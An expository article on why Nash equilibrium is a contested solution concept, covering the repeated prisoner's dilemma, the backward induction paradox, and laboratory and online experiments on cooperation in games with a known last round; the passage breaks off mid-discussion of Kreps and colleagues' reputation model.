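# Why Nash equilibrium is a contested solution concept: the repeated prisoner's dilemma and other counterexamples

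## What a Nash equilibrium is and what it is supposed to tell us

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do, such as firms setting prices or drivers choosing a side of the road. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The mathematician John Nash defined it in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) and shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics for it. It is now the field's standard solution concept, meaning a rule for deciding which ways of playing a game count as its solution.

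Game theorists also argue a lot about Nash equilibrium. In some simple games it selects play that looks foolish. In others it allows so many kinds of play that it hardly narrows anything down, or it selects play that real players never arrive at. How much these games count against the concept depends on what it is meant to do, and people have wanted it to do several different things.

### Games, payoffs and strategies

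A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number, not necessarily an amount of money, that measures how much the player values the outcome. In *Philosophy of Game Theory*, the philosophers Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen say that one of the theory's most important principles is that payoffs include everything that may affect a player's choice, including concern for other people. So someone who objects to a game's solution because decent players would care about each other has usually changed the payoffs and is describing a different game.

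A strategy is a complete plan that settles what the player does in every situation the game could reach, even situations that the player's own earlier moves would rule out. This completeness answers an old objection to a model of competing firms. In 1838 the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot modelled a few firms that each choose how much to produce, and he looked for outputs at which each firm's choice is best for it given the others' choices, which is Nash's idea applied to one case. Myerson (1999) recounts in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory* that it came to seem irrational for the manager of one firm to assume that a rival's output would stay the same if he changed his own. The mathematicians Émile Borel, in 1921, and John von Neumann, in 1928, supplied the answer. If a strategy covers every contingency, the rival's reaction is already part of the rival's strategy,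 so we can, without loss of generality, treat the players as choosing whole strategies, each in ignorance of the other's choice.

Nash's theory is about non-cooperative games, in which players cannot make enforceable agreements. The name is a little misleading, because players in such games may still help each other.

### The equilibrium condition

A best response is a strategy that pays a player at least as much as any other, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. Write uᵢ for the payoff of player i, s\*ᵢ for that player's strategy in the equilibrium, and s\*₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone else. Then the condition is

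uᵢ(s\*ᵢ, s\*₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s\*₋ᵢ)

for every player i and every strategy sᵢ that i could play instead. The economists Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, put it as an announcement test: if all the players announced their strategies at the same moment, nobody would want to reconsider.

The inequality is weak, so a player in equilibrium may have other strategies with the same payoff. It also covers only departures by one player at a time, so two players who departed together might both gain.

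A strategy is strictly dominated if another strategy gives the player a higher payoff no matter what the other players do. A strictly dominated strategy is never a best response, so it cannot be part of a Nash equilibrium, as Nash noted in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951).

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

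| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominated and appears in no equilibrium, which leaves only mutual defection. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who alone switched to cooperating would get 0 instead of 1.

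Defecting is the better choice however likely the other player is to cooperate. If the other cooperates with probability q, cooperating gives 3q on average and defecting gives 5q + (1 − q). Defecting therefore gives 1 + q more, which is positive for every q. So the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players defect, and both would prefer the outcome in which they both cooperate.

According to Holt and Roth, the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran a prisoner's dilemma game at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force-funded research centre, in January 1950, the month Nash's paper appeared. They wanted to show that the equilibrium would not necessarily predict behaviour well. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, saw their payoffs on a blackboard and made up a story to go with them, about two prisoners who each have an incentive to confess although both would be better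 off if neither did. According to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), Tucker needed the story for a seminar he had agreed to give to psychologists at Stanford.

### Why players sometimes have to randomise

Not every game has an equilibrium in which each player simply picks an option. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match, and Column wins 1 from Row if they differ.

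| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In each of the four cells the loser would rather have shown the other side, so no cell is an equilibrium. There is one if players may use mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over the pure strategies, heads and tails. Suppose Column shows heads with probability q. Row then gets 2q − 1 on average from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. If q is above one half, Row's best response is to always show heads. Column's best response to that is to always show tails, which makes q zero, so q cannot be above one half in equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out any q below one half. Column must therefore mix evenly, and similarly so must Row. When both do, each gets 0 on average and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

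Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies, has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. Games with infinitely many strategies may have none. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, there is no equilibrium, because there is always a larger number to switch to. Von Neumann had already proved the corresponding result for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

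The 1951 version of the proof starts with any set of mixed strategies, one per player. For each player, it shifts some probability towards the pure strategies that would give a higher payoff than the player's current mix, with larger shifts towards those that would give a much higher payoff. This rule is continuous and turns every set of mixed strategies into a set of mixed strategies. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result in topology, the rule must leave at least one set unchanged. In that set, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. This is because every mix uses at least one pure strategy that does no better than the mix as a whole, and that strategy's share would shrink if the rule were shifting probability to better ones.

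The proof establishes only that an equilibrium exists. It does not show that players who adjusted their behaviour in such a way would ever reach one, or that there is only one. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give a player the same payoff, but Nash pointed out in 1950 that this need not hold in general.

Mixed strategies also raise a puzzle. Against an opponent who mixes evenly in matching pennies, always showing heads gives the same expected payoff as tossing the coin, so a player seems to have no reason to toss it. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen regard this as a grave problem for the idea that players deliberately randomise. Two other interpretations avoid the problem and keep the mathematics unchanged. In one, the probabilities are shares of a population, half of whom always show heads. In the other, which the economist John Harsanyi worked out, one player's mixed strategy represents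 the other players' uncertainty about what that player will do.

### Three jobs

People use a Nash equilibrium as advice, as a prediction of a single play, and as a description of where behaviour settles over time.

Holt and Roth present a case for equilibrium as advice. Suppose an adviser tells every player what to do. If the advice is not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better to ignore it when the others follow theirs. No player has this reason to ignore equilibrium advice. This also makes an equilibrium a self-enforcing agreement, which players will keep without a court if they expect the others to keep it. But the argument shows only that equilibrium advice is good for a player whose opponents follow it too.

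The other two jobs both appear in Nash's doctoral thesis, also from 1950, which Kuhn and colleagues quote at length. For a game played once, Nash asked what a "rational" prediction of rational players' behavior would be. He required that the prediction be unique, that the players be able to deduce it and use it, and that knowing it not lead any of them to act against it. The last requirement is the equilibrium condition. A forecast that fails it would be false as soon as the players believed it. Nash called this interpretation "rationalistic and idealizing", and it does rest on strong assumptions, since the players have to know the whole structure of the game and all deduce the same answer.

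The requirement of uniqueness is the weakest part, and Nash seems to have known this. In 1951 he used the word "solution" only for games in which players can combine their strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium. One of his examples pays both players 1 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, but if each player aims at a different one, both get −10. Nash labelled this game "unsolvable".

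The thesis also contains what Nash called the "mass-action" interpretation, which does not require clever players. Each position in the game has a large population, whose members are drawn at random to play repeatedly and learn from experience how well each pure strategy does. If the share of people using each strategy is stable and people have learned which strategies work best, they use only strategies that are best against the current mix, so the shares form an equilibrium. Nash expected at best an approximate equilibrium in practice.

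Stability is a strong assumption here. At the 1994 seminar the economist Jörgen Weibull made the idea precise with equations for how the share of people using each strategy changes. If people occasionally move towards strategies that do better than average, including ones nobody is using, then any state in which the shares stay constant is a Nash equilibrium. If people only copy the strategies they see around them, a constant state may not be a Nash equilibrium, because everyone may be using a poor strategy and nobody tries the better one. Neither result implies that the shares will settle down, and in some games they never do.

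Few people knew of this second reading for decades. The 1951 paper reproduced most of the thesis but left out the section on interpretation, and when Kuhn asked Nash why at the seminar, Nash could not remember. Giocoli (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, thinks the omission helps to explain why economists neglected the concept for so long. The citation indexes record only 63 citations of the 1950 paper from 1966 to 1983. Economists after the war wanted to know how an economy gets to an equilibrium, and the part of Nash's work that addressed this question was in an unpublished thesis.

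Since the three jobs rest on different assumptions, a counterexample to the concept in one may not count against it in another. If many people cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma played for money, that counts against the prediction but not the advice, because a player who cares only about the money still earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. A defender can reply that the cooperators care about more than money, so the experimenter wrote down the wrong payoffs. This may be true, but anyone who makes this reply every time is no longer predicting anything. Or take two drivers who meet on an unmarked road and come from countries that drive on different sides. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. The concept describes settled behaviour within each country, but it does not help these two drivers choose a side.

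A Nash equilibrium can be useful even when it fails to predict what people do. Holt and Roth value the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma because it shows that individual incentives work against cooperation, which will therefore be hard to sustain even if people often manage it. Myerson defends equilibrium as a tool for studying institutions. If an analyst predicts behaviour that is not an equilibrium, at least one person could do better just by understanding the situation, and any bad result might be that person's mistake. Assuming equilibrium excludes such mistakes, so any remaining bad results are due to the rules. This is a good reason to compute equilibria but, as Myerson says, it doesn't prove that an analyst should look at nothing else.

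### The charges

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern 2008) collects most of the standing complaints. A game's only equilibrium can be implausible both as advice and as a forecast, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where "irrational" players who cooperate for a while do much better than those who play the equilibrium. Many games have several equilibria, and players who meet once cannot tell which one to play. Even with a single equilibrium, it is unclear how players in a one-off encounter would come to hold correct beliefs about each other. The definition also ignores the computation needed to find a best response and the chance that some player is faulty or does something nobody expected. The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1965 that the definition puts no condition on what players do after someone departs from the equilibrium, so an equilibrium can rest on a threat that the player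 making it would not want to carry out.

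## The prisoner's dilemma with a known last round: the argument for defecting every time

Suppose the same two players play the prisoner's dilemma 100 times in a row, and both know from the start that round 100 is the last. They see each other's move after each round and add up their payoffs at the end. The single game, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, is the stage game of this repeated game. The standard analysis has both players defecting in all 100 rounds. This holds even though repetition seems to help cooperation by letting each player punish a defection in later rounds.

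A strategy in this game specifies a move for round 1 and a move in each later round for every possible history of play. Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, count the strategies that depend only on the other player's past moves. A ten-round game has about 10³⁰⁸ of them. That is too many to find the equilibria by checking every pair, so we need an argument instead.

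### Working back from round 100

Backward induction starts with the last move and works back to the first. In round 100, the players have no later rounds to influence, so whatever happened before, they face a single prisoner's dilemma, and each does better by defecting.

Both players will defect in round 100 whatever they do in round 99, so a move in round 99 affects only that round's payoff, and defecting is again better. The same reasoning applies in round 98, where the players can assume that both will defect in rounds 99 and 100, and in every earlier round back to round 1.

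By this argument, each player should defect in every round, whatever has happened before, even if both have always cooperated. Defecting after every history is also the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium whose strategies would still be in equilibrium from any point the game could reach, including points those strategies would never lead to. The same argument works for two rounds or a million.

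Each step back adds another belief that the players must hold. In round 99, a player has to expect the other to choose sensibly in round 100. In round 98, a player has to expect that the other will expect this in round 99. By round 1, the chain is 99 expectations long. Game theorists usually cover them all by assuming common knowledge of rationality, which means that each player is rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows it, and so on indefinitely.

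### Why no Nash equilibrium has any cooperation in it

Players do not cooperate in any Nash equilibrium of this game, and the proof does not use backward induction. This needs a separate proof because backward induction finds only strategies that are sensible at every point of the game. The Nash condition is weaker, so it could have allowed equilibria in which players cooperate for fear of a punishment that is never carried out.

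Suppose that in some Nash equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies, a player cooperates with positive probability somewhere on the equilibrium path, the course of play that results when both players follow the equilibrium. Since there are only 100 rounds, there is a last round t in which this happens. Play then has some chance of reaching a point in round t where one player, Row, may cooperate, and both players are certain to defect in every later round.

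If Row cooperates in round t, Row then gets 1 in each of the remaining 100 − t rounds. Suppose Row instead defects in round t and in every later round. Column moves in round t without seeing Row's move, so Row gains in that round just as in the single game. Column may react in any way in later rounds, but a player who defects gets at least 1 whatever the other does, so Row does no worse than before in any of them. Row therefore gains by switching, and the supposed equilibrium was not an equilibrium. Hence both players defect in every round on the path of every Nash equilibrium.

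Punishment fails here because the worst Column can do is defect, which holds Row to 1 a round, and Row would get that after round t anyway. The threat of punishment might work in a stage game whose equilibrium gave players more than the lowest payoff their opponents could hold them to.

### One path, many strategies

Constant defection is the only equilibrium path of the finitely repeated game, but many different pairs of strategies lead to it. Halpern and many others therefore overstate the result when they write that the only Nash equilibrium is to always defect.

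For example, suppose each player plans to defect in every round, except that if both cooperate in round 1, each will cooperate in round 2. Neither player can trigger the exception alone, because the other will defect in round 1. So neither can gain by changing strategy, and the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Backward induction rules it out because, if both did cooperate in round 1, each would get a higher payoff by defecting in round 2.

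The exception must be one that a single player cannot profitably trigger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives two examples of strategies that are supposed to form an equilibrium with constant defection. In the first, a player defects until that same player has cooperated twice, which never happens, and this example is sound. In the second, a player defects unless the opponent cooperated in round 15. That strategy does as well as any other against a constant defector, but with the payoffs used here, the constant defector would do better by cooperating in round 15. Doing so lowers that player's payoff by 1 in that round, but defecting against a cooperator in round 16 then brings 5 instead of 1, for a net gain of at least 3.

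With other payoffs, inviting cooperation may lose a player more than it gains. Lindgren and Verendel study players they call Followers, who defect in round 1 but switch to cooperating if the other player cooperated in that round. Among the strategies in the study, some Followers can be in equilibrium with constant defectors when the payoff for mutual defection is more than half that for mutual cooperation and the payoff for cooperating alone is zero. The two types get the same payoff against each other, so Followers can spread by chance through a population of defectors, and inviting cooperation may then become worthwhile. In many of the study's simulations, the population cycles instead of settling on defection. Parts of a strategy that are never used in equilibrium can therefore determine whether the equilibrium lasts.

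### 100 each or 300 each

Two players get 100 each if they always defect, 280 each if they cooperate for 90 rounds and then defect, and 300 each if they always cooperate. Halpern's complaint about the repeated game is based on this gap.

The standard reply is that this comparison changes both players' strategies, but each player controls only their own. Suppose the other player will cooperate as long as you do, but plans to defect from a certain round on. You can copy that plan or start defecting one round earlier.

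| The other plans to defect from | Your total if you copy the plan | Your total if you defect one round earlier |
|---|---|---|
| never | 300 | 302 |
| round 100 | 298 | 300 |
| round 99 | 296 | 298 |
| round 50 | 198 | 200 |
| round 2 | 102 | 104 |

If both players plan to stop cooperating in the same round, either can gain 2 by stopping one round earlier. Lindgren and Verendel point out that no fixed procedure can choose the best round to stop cooperating, because a player could beat it by stopping one round sooner. If both players keep moving their stopping round earlier, they end up defecting from round 1, and each gets 200 less than if both had cooperated throughout.

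This explains why mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, but it does not show that a player should defect in round 1. The best response to someone who will defect from round 91 is to defect from round 90, for a total of 282. Defecting in every round against the same person gives a total of 104.

Constant defection is the best plan only for a player who is almost sure that the other will also defect very early. Suppose that with probability p the other player cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good, and otherwise always defects. A player who cooperates through round 99 as long as the other does, then defects in round 100, gets 302 against the first type and 99 against the second. Constant defection gets 104 and 100. The cooperative plan is therefore better on average whenever p is greater than 1/199, or about half a percent.

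Advice to defect from the start therefore requires a reason to be nearly certain about what the other player will do. Common knowledge of rationality is supposed to provide that reason. Experience does not, since people in experiments often cooperate for most of a game like this.

### The backward induction paradox

The proof about Nash equilibria assumes that each player's strategy is a best response to the other's actual strategy. Backward induction goes further and is meant to show that rational players would arrive at constant defection by reasoning alone. This requires working out what a player would do after seeing the other cooperate, but the argument's own conclusion is that no rational player ever cooperates.

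Suppose both players have defected in the first 97 rounds, and Row then cooperates in round 98. Column, who defected again, is surprised but might decide that Row made a mistake, and keep defecting. Row then gets 0, 1 and 1 in the last three rounds, for a total of 2, instead of the 3 that Row would have got by defecting in all of them.

But Column might instead suspect that Row is not a careful reasoner and has started to play tit-for-tat, cooperating once and then copying Column's previous move. In that case Row would defect in round 99. Column would lose 1 by cooperating in that round, but Row would then cooperate in round 100, when Column could defect and gain 4. So Column should cooperate in round 99 if it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that Row is playing tit-for-tat. A perfectly rational Row who foresaw this would defect in round 99 and collect 0, 5 and 1 in the last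 three rounds, a total of 6. Cooperating in round 98 would then have been rational, and the proof that a rational player never does so would fail.

But if it was rational, Column was wrong to take it as a sign of irrationality. The assumptions seem to imply both that Row should always defect and that Row would do better by not always defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this version of the problem to the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Cristina Bicchieri.

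### The case against the argument

In 1987 the economist Ken Binmore questioned backward induction, arguing that rational players would not necessarily stick to their backward induction strategies once somebody had departed from the path. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a player who sees such a departure must conclude either that the opponent is rational and has slipped at every move so far, or that the opponent is not rational. A slip is easy to believe after one odd move but not after 50 cooperative moves in a row, yet backward induction still requires the player to expect defection in the next round. Binmore rejects the premise that players would go on believing in each other's rationality after such evidence.

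Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, also reject that premise. They accept that the players may start with a common belief that both are rational, but deny that the players are entitled to assume this belief will last into later rounds whatever anyone does. Sugden (1991) gives a fuller account, which treats knowledge and belief separately.

If the players know that they are both rational, a move that no rational player would make cannot happen. Defecting is rational only if it brings a higher payoff than cooperating would, so we need to know what would happen after cooperating. Column's response would depend on how Column explained the move, but the assumptions rule out every explanation. Sugden concludes that common knowledge of rationality cannot be assumed in some games.

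If the players only believe, rather than know, that they are both rational, a surprising move is possible, and Column can respond to it by changing a belief. Column might decide that Row is irrational, or that Row thinks Column is irrational, or that Row thinks Column thinks Row is irrational. Sugden sees no grounds for calling any of these unreasonable. If Column decides that Row is irrational, Column has to predict how an irrational person plays, but the assumptions are only about rational people.

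Sugden nevertheless admits that the backward induction result follows if the players hold on to their common belief for as long as the evidence allows. He shows that in a three-move version of the centipede game, the result holds only if the first player thinks that, after an irrational first move, the second player would assign a probability of at most one in ten to another irrational move. It is odd that premises about rational players should imply anything about how irrational ones behave. Sugden argues that this happens because the assumption of entrenched common belief goes beyond rationality. He compares it to an equilibrium condition, which may or may not hold and which we cannot assume merely because the players are rational.

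Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, reaches a similar conclusion from a particular game in which players take turns. He argues that even if rationality is common belief at the start, departing from the subgame perfect equilibrium can be rational when that belief does not last throughout play. He then shows that the belief cannot last throughout every possible play of the game.

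In reply, *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* replaces the disputed premise with a weaker assumption, that the players do not believe they will be irrational later. A player's decision to defect in later rounds then justifies a presumption that they will, which new evidence can overturn. This supports a weaker conclusion, that two initially rational players would decide to always defect.

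### Aumann's defence

The economist Robert Aumann defended backward induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). The paper proves that if rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move, play follows the backward induction path. The theorem does not cover the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the two players move at the same time in each round, but it does cover a version in which one of them moves first in each round.

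The theorem uses a demanding notion that Aumann calls substantive rationality. It requires that a player would choose rationally at each of their possible moves, even those they know they will never get to make. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) contrasts this with material rationality, which covers only the moves that players actually make. Common knowledge of material rationality does not lead to the backward induction outcome in every game.

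Aumann rejects the critics' claim that a departure from the path would destroy the argument's assumption of common knowledge of rationality. The critics object that the first player is supposed to stop because of what would happen if he continued, even though his continuing would contradict that assumption. Aumann calls this objection unsound. Whatever players know is true, so when they have common knowledge of rationality, no deviation actually occurs that could lead them to revise it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with him on this point and adds that Pettit and Sugden's argument is really about common belief, which can be wrong.

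Aumann also shows that the argument for the centipede game does not need hypothetical moves. He reasons from the last move that play could reach and shows that the previous player would already have stopped. The same method works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though its moves are simultaneous. Suppose material rationality is common knowledge, and let t be the last round in which either player cooperates in any course of play consistent with this assumption. A player who cooperates in round t knows that nobody will cooperate afterwards, and so expects a payoff of 1 in each later round. Defecting from round t on would bring more in round t and at least 1 in each later round, however the other player reacted. A rational player who knew this would not cooperate in round t, so neither player ever cooperates.

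For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then, common knowledge of rationality does imply constant defection, and this argument needs no theory of how people respond to surprises. A critic can still object, as Sugden does, that players could not have such knowledge. A critic can also object that real players could have at most a shared belief in one another's rationality, in which case Row may cooperate in round 98 because Row expects Column to be surprised.

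## How people play the prisoner's dilemma with a known last round

People who play a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round usually cooperate for much of the game and defect near the end. Nash equilibrium predicts constant defection, so it is a poor guide to a single play of the repeated game. It might still describe how people end up playing if they move towards constant defection as they gain experience. To test this, researchers have had the same people play the whole repeated game many times with changing partners, and for decades their results seemed to conflict.

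### The first trial

In 1950 at RAND, Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play the prisoner's dilemma 100 times in a row. The two often cooperated instead of settling on the equilibrium.

Flood's 1952 report on the trial included comments by Nash in a footnote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash pointed out that cooperation over 100 rounds does not show that defecting in a single game would be irrational. He also doubted that people could reason backwards through 100 moves, so he would not have expected them to reach the equilibrium. Around the same time, Howard Raiffa, another early game theorist, ran similar games informally and found that even "tutored" players did not follow the backward argument.

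### Two experiments that disagreed

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) gave players time to learn by having 35 first-year students at Bielefeld each play 25 ten-round games, with a new anonymous opponent each game. Each player earned 60 pfennigs a round if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 145 and the cooperator lost 50. The students also wrote down a reason for every move.

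The students first learned to cooperate. In the first five games, 18% of pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds and then both defected in every round after the first defection. In the last five games, 96% did. Meanwhile, the round in which students planned to first defect moved earlier, from an average of 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25.

The estimates of these intentions are partly guesswork. In 198 of 621 cases the opponent defected first, so the researchers couldn't see when the student would have defected. They estimated it from the student's written reasons, or from stated expectations and earlier play.

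Selten and Stoecker explained the drift with a simple learning rule. A student whose opponent defected first, or in the same round, sometimes plans to defect one round earlier in the next game. A student who defected first sometimes plans to wait one round longer, because the opponent might have gone on cooperating. Students moved in a direction that the rule excludes in only 21 of 585 cases. The rule does not imply that cooperation must vanish, and Selten and Stoecker left open whether it would. By the last game, the average round in which students planned to defect was 5.5 in one group and 9.0 in another.

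Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the opposite trend. One of their groups also played 20 ten-round games, each with a new partner. The average round of the first defection rose from 1.5 in the first game to 5.5 in the last. These players seemed to learn from experience to cooperate for longer.

### How payoffs and length affect cooperation

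Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalyzed the raw data from five earlier experiments, including Andreoni and Miller's, with 340 subjects. Average cooperation rose with experience in every ten-round game and fell in every game of two or four rounds.

Many researchers think people cooperate more in long games because backward induction takes more steps, which is close to Nash's explanation. A longer game also makes cooperation more valuable. It adds rounds in which both players can earn the payoff from mutual cooperation, while a player who stops cooperating as soon as the partner defects can still be betrayed only once.

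To measure this, rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Let g be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, and ℓ the loss from cooperating against a defector. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, g is 1 and ℓ is 0.5. Suppose a game has H rounds and players consider only two strategies, always defecting and grim trigger, which cooperates until either player defects and then defects for good.

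Two grim players get H each, and two constant defectors get 0. When the two types meet, the defector gets 1 + g and the grim player gets −ℓ. If the other player is grim with probability p, the two strategies do equally well when

pH − (1 − p)ℓ = p(1 + g), which gives p = ℓ / ((H − 1) + ℓ − g).

This value of p is the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting. A player does better by always defecting if they think the probability that the other player is grim is below p, so a small basin favours cooperation. For the 100-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the basin size is 0.5/98.5, or 1/197. The figure of 1/199 for the same game was slightly lower because the cooperative plan there included defecting in round 100.

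In the five earlier experiments, the longer games nearly always had the smaller basins, so Embrey and colleagues ran a new experiment to separate the effects of game length and basin size. Students at New York University played either 20 or 30 repeated games with random partners. Each student played games of either four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation always paid 51 and mutual defection 39. With the easy payoffs, a lone defector got 63 and a lone cooperator 22. With the difficult payoffs, they got 87 and 5.

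The easy payoffs give g = 24/12 − 1 = 1 and ℓ = 17/12, or about 1.42. The difficult ones give g = 48/12 − 1 = 3 and ℓ = 34/12, or about 2.83. The paper's text lists g as 2.5 for the difficult game, but this must be a slip, because one of its tables has 3, and only 3 gives the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game the same basin, as intended.

| Game | Basin of always defecting | Cooperation in round 1, games 1–15 | Cooperation in round 1, games 16–30 | Cooperation in last round, games 16–30 |
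|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 1.00 | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 0.41 | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 0.41 | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 0.19 | 80% | 88% | 3% |

In the difficult four-round game, always defecting earns as much as grim trigger even against an opponent who is certain to play grim trigger, and cooperation was rare and falling. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90%. Constant defection is the only equilibrium path in all four games, so equilibrium theory does not explain these differences.

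If people cooperated because they could not reason back through many rounds, the difficult eight-round game should have produced more first-round cooperation than the easy four-round game. The two rates were not statistically different. This is weak evidence against Nash's explanation, because the experiment had only three sessions for each game and could have missed a modest effect. The 12-point gap in the later games is also in the direction Nash's explanation predicts. Finally, a comparison of four-round and eight-round games is little evidence about how people reason in a 100-round game.

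### Threshold strategies

The size of the basin does not explain why the two older experiments disagreed, because it was 0.14 for Selten and Stoecker's payoffs and 0.15 for Andreoni and Miller's. Embrey and colleagues trace the disagreement to how people learn.

A player with a threshold strategy cooperates until a chosen round, the threshold, and defects from then on. If either player defects before that round, the threshold player defects for the rest of the game. Always defecting is the threshold strategy with its threshold at round 1, and grim trigger is the one with its threshold after the last round. The best response to a threshold strategy that cooperates at first is to start defecting one round earlier.

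Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting instead of playing this way. Across the five earlier experiments, 52% of play in the first game fitted some threshold strategy, compared with 79% in the last game. In the new experiment, the share rose from 60% to 85%.

Learning to use a threshold can look like learning to cooperate. Suppose a player always means to cooperate before round 5 and defect from then on, but at first carries out this plan correctly only 60% of the time. Some early games will include a mistaken defection in round 1 or 2. As the mistakes disappear, the first defection comes later on average, although the player has not become more cooperative.

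This pushed the first defection later, while the players who had settled on thresholds were moving them earlier. Which effect was larger depended on the payoffs, the length of the game and the number of games played. Among pairs who both cooperated in round 1 of the easy eight-round game, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved one round earlier with every ten games played. Selten and Stoecker were therefore right that experienced players move toward earlier defection, but the change is slow, and after 30 games the most common breakdown had still not reached round 1.

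To see how cooperation would change over longer play, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated more games. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation was still above 80% after 1,000 games, though slowly falling. In the other three versions, overall cooperation soon dropped below 10%. The payoffs caused much of this difference. When the simulated students from the easy eight-round game played with the difficult payoffs, their cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games.

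Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, found something similar in simulated populations where successful strategies spread. Defectors eventually wiped out cooperation, but the population could first spend a long time in a seemingly stable state of partial cooperation.

### A month of play

No laboratory session lasts long enough to check such a forecast, so Mao, Dworkin and colleagues brought people back to an online experiment on 20 consecutive weekdays (*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2017). They recruited 113 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The 94 who stayed to the end played 20 ten-round games a day with random partners. In each round, both players got 5 if they cooperated and 3 if they defected. If only one defected,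 the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 1.

In the first week, players defected earlier and earlier, as in the shorter experiments, but this shift toward earlier defection stopped after about day 7. The overall rate of cooperation stayed above 84% all month.

The researchers attribute this to 36 players, almost 40% of the total, who kept cooperating until their partner defected. These players followed that rule in at least 80% of their games after the first week, and on every day except the first they earned less than the others. Most of the other 58 moved to defecting first between rounds 7 and 10.

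Such a minority can stop the drift. Suppose that 40% of partners cooperate until betrayed and the rest defect from round 7. A player who defects from round 6 earns 7 + 4 × 3 = 19 over the last five rounds. A player who plans to defect only in round 10 earns 27 against a partner who cooperates until betrayed and 15 against one who defects from round 7. That averages 19.8, so defecting one round before everyone else is no longer the best plan.

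Mao and colleagues got a similar result from simulations of learning players. Cooperation unravelled almost to the first round within 400 games when no players were steady cooperators, but remained stable for at least 4,000 games when 40% were. Around 10% were needed to stop it from unravelling completely.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The players were split into two groups of fewer than 60, so each met the same partners several times, though anonymously, and could have hoped that cooperating would keep the whole group cooperative. Cooperation also recovered overnight, rising by 17 percentage points in round 9 and 14 in round 10 between the last game of one day and the first game of the next. This recovery may have helped to halt the drift, and the simulations did not reproduce it.

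### A partner who might play tit-for-tat

*Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that selfish and rational players may cooperate if they are slightly unsure about each other. For example, there may be a small chance that Column plays tit-for-tat without calculating, cooperating first and then copying Row's previous move. Unlike a grim player, a tit-for-tat player goes back to cooperating once the other does. Tit-for-tat never earns more than its opponent in a match, but it did very well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments between computer programs because it earned so much when matched with other cooperative programs.

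Suppose Column is rational and 50 rounds are left. If Column immediately makes a move that a tit-for-tat player would not make, Row learns that Column is rational, and both defect from then on. Column then gets at most 5 + 49 = 54 from the 50 rounds. If Column keeps imitating tit-for-tat and Row keeps cooperating, Column gets 3 a round. Row also has a reason to keep cooperating, since a partner who copies Row's moves will reward cooperation whether or not that partner is really a tit-for-tat player.

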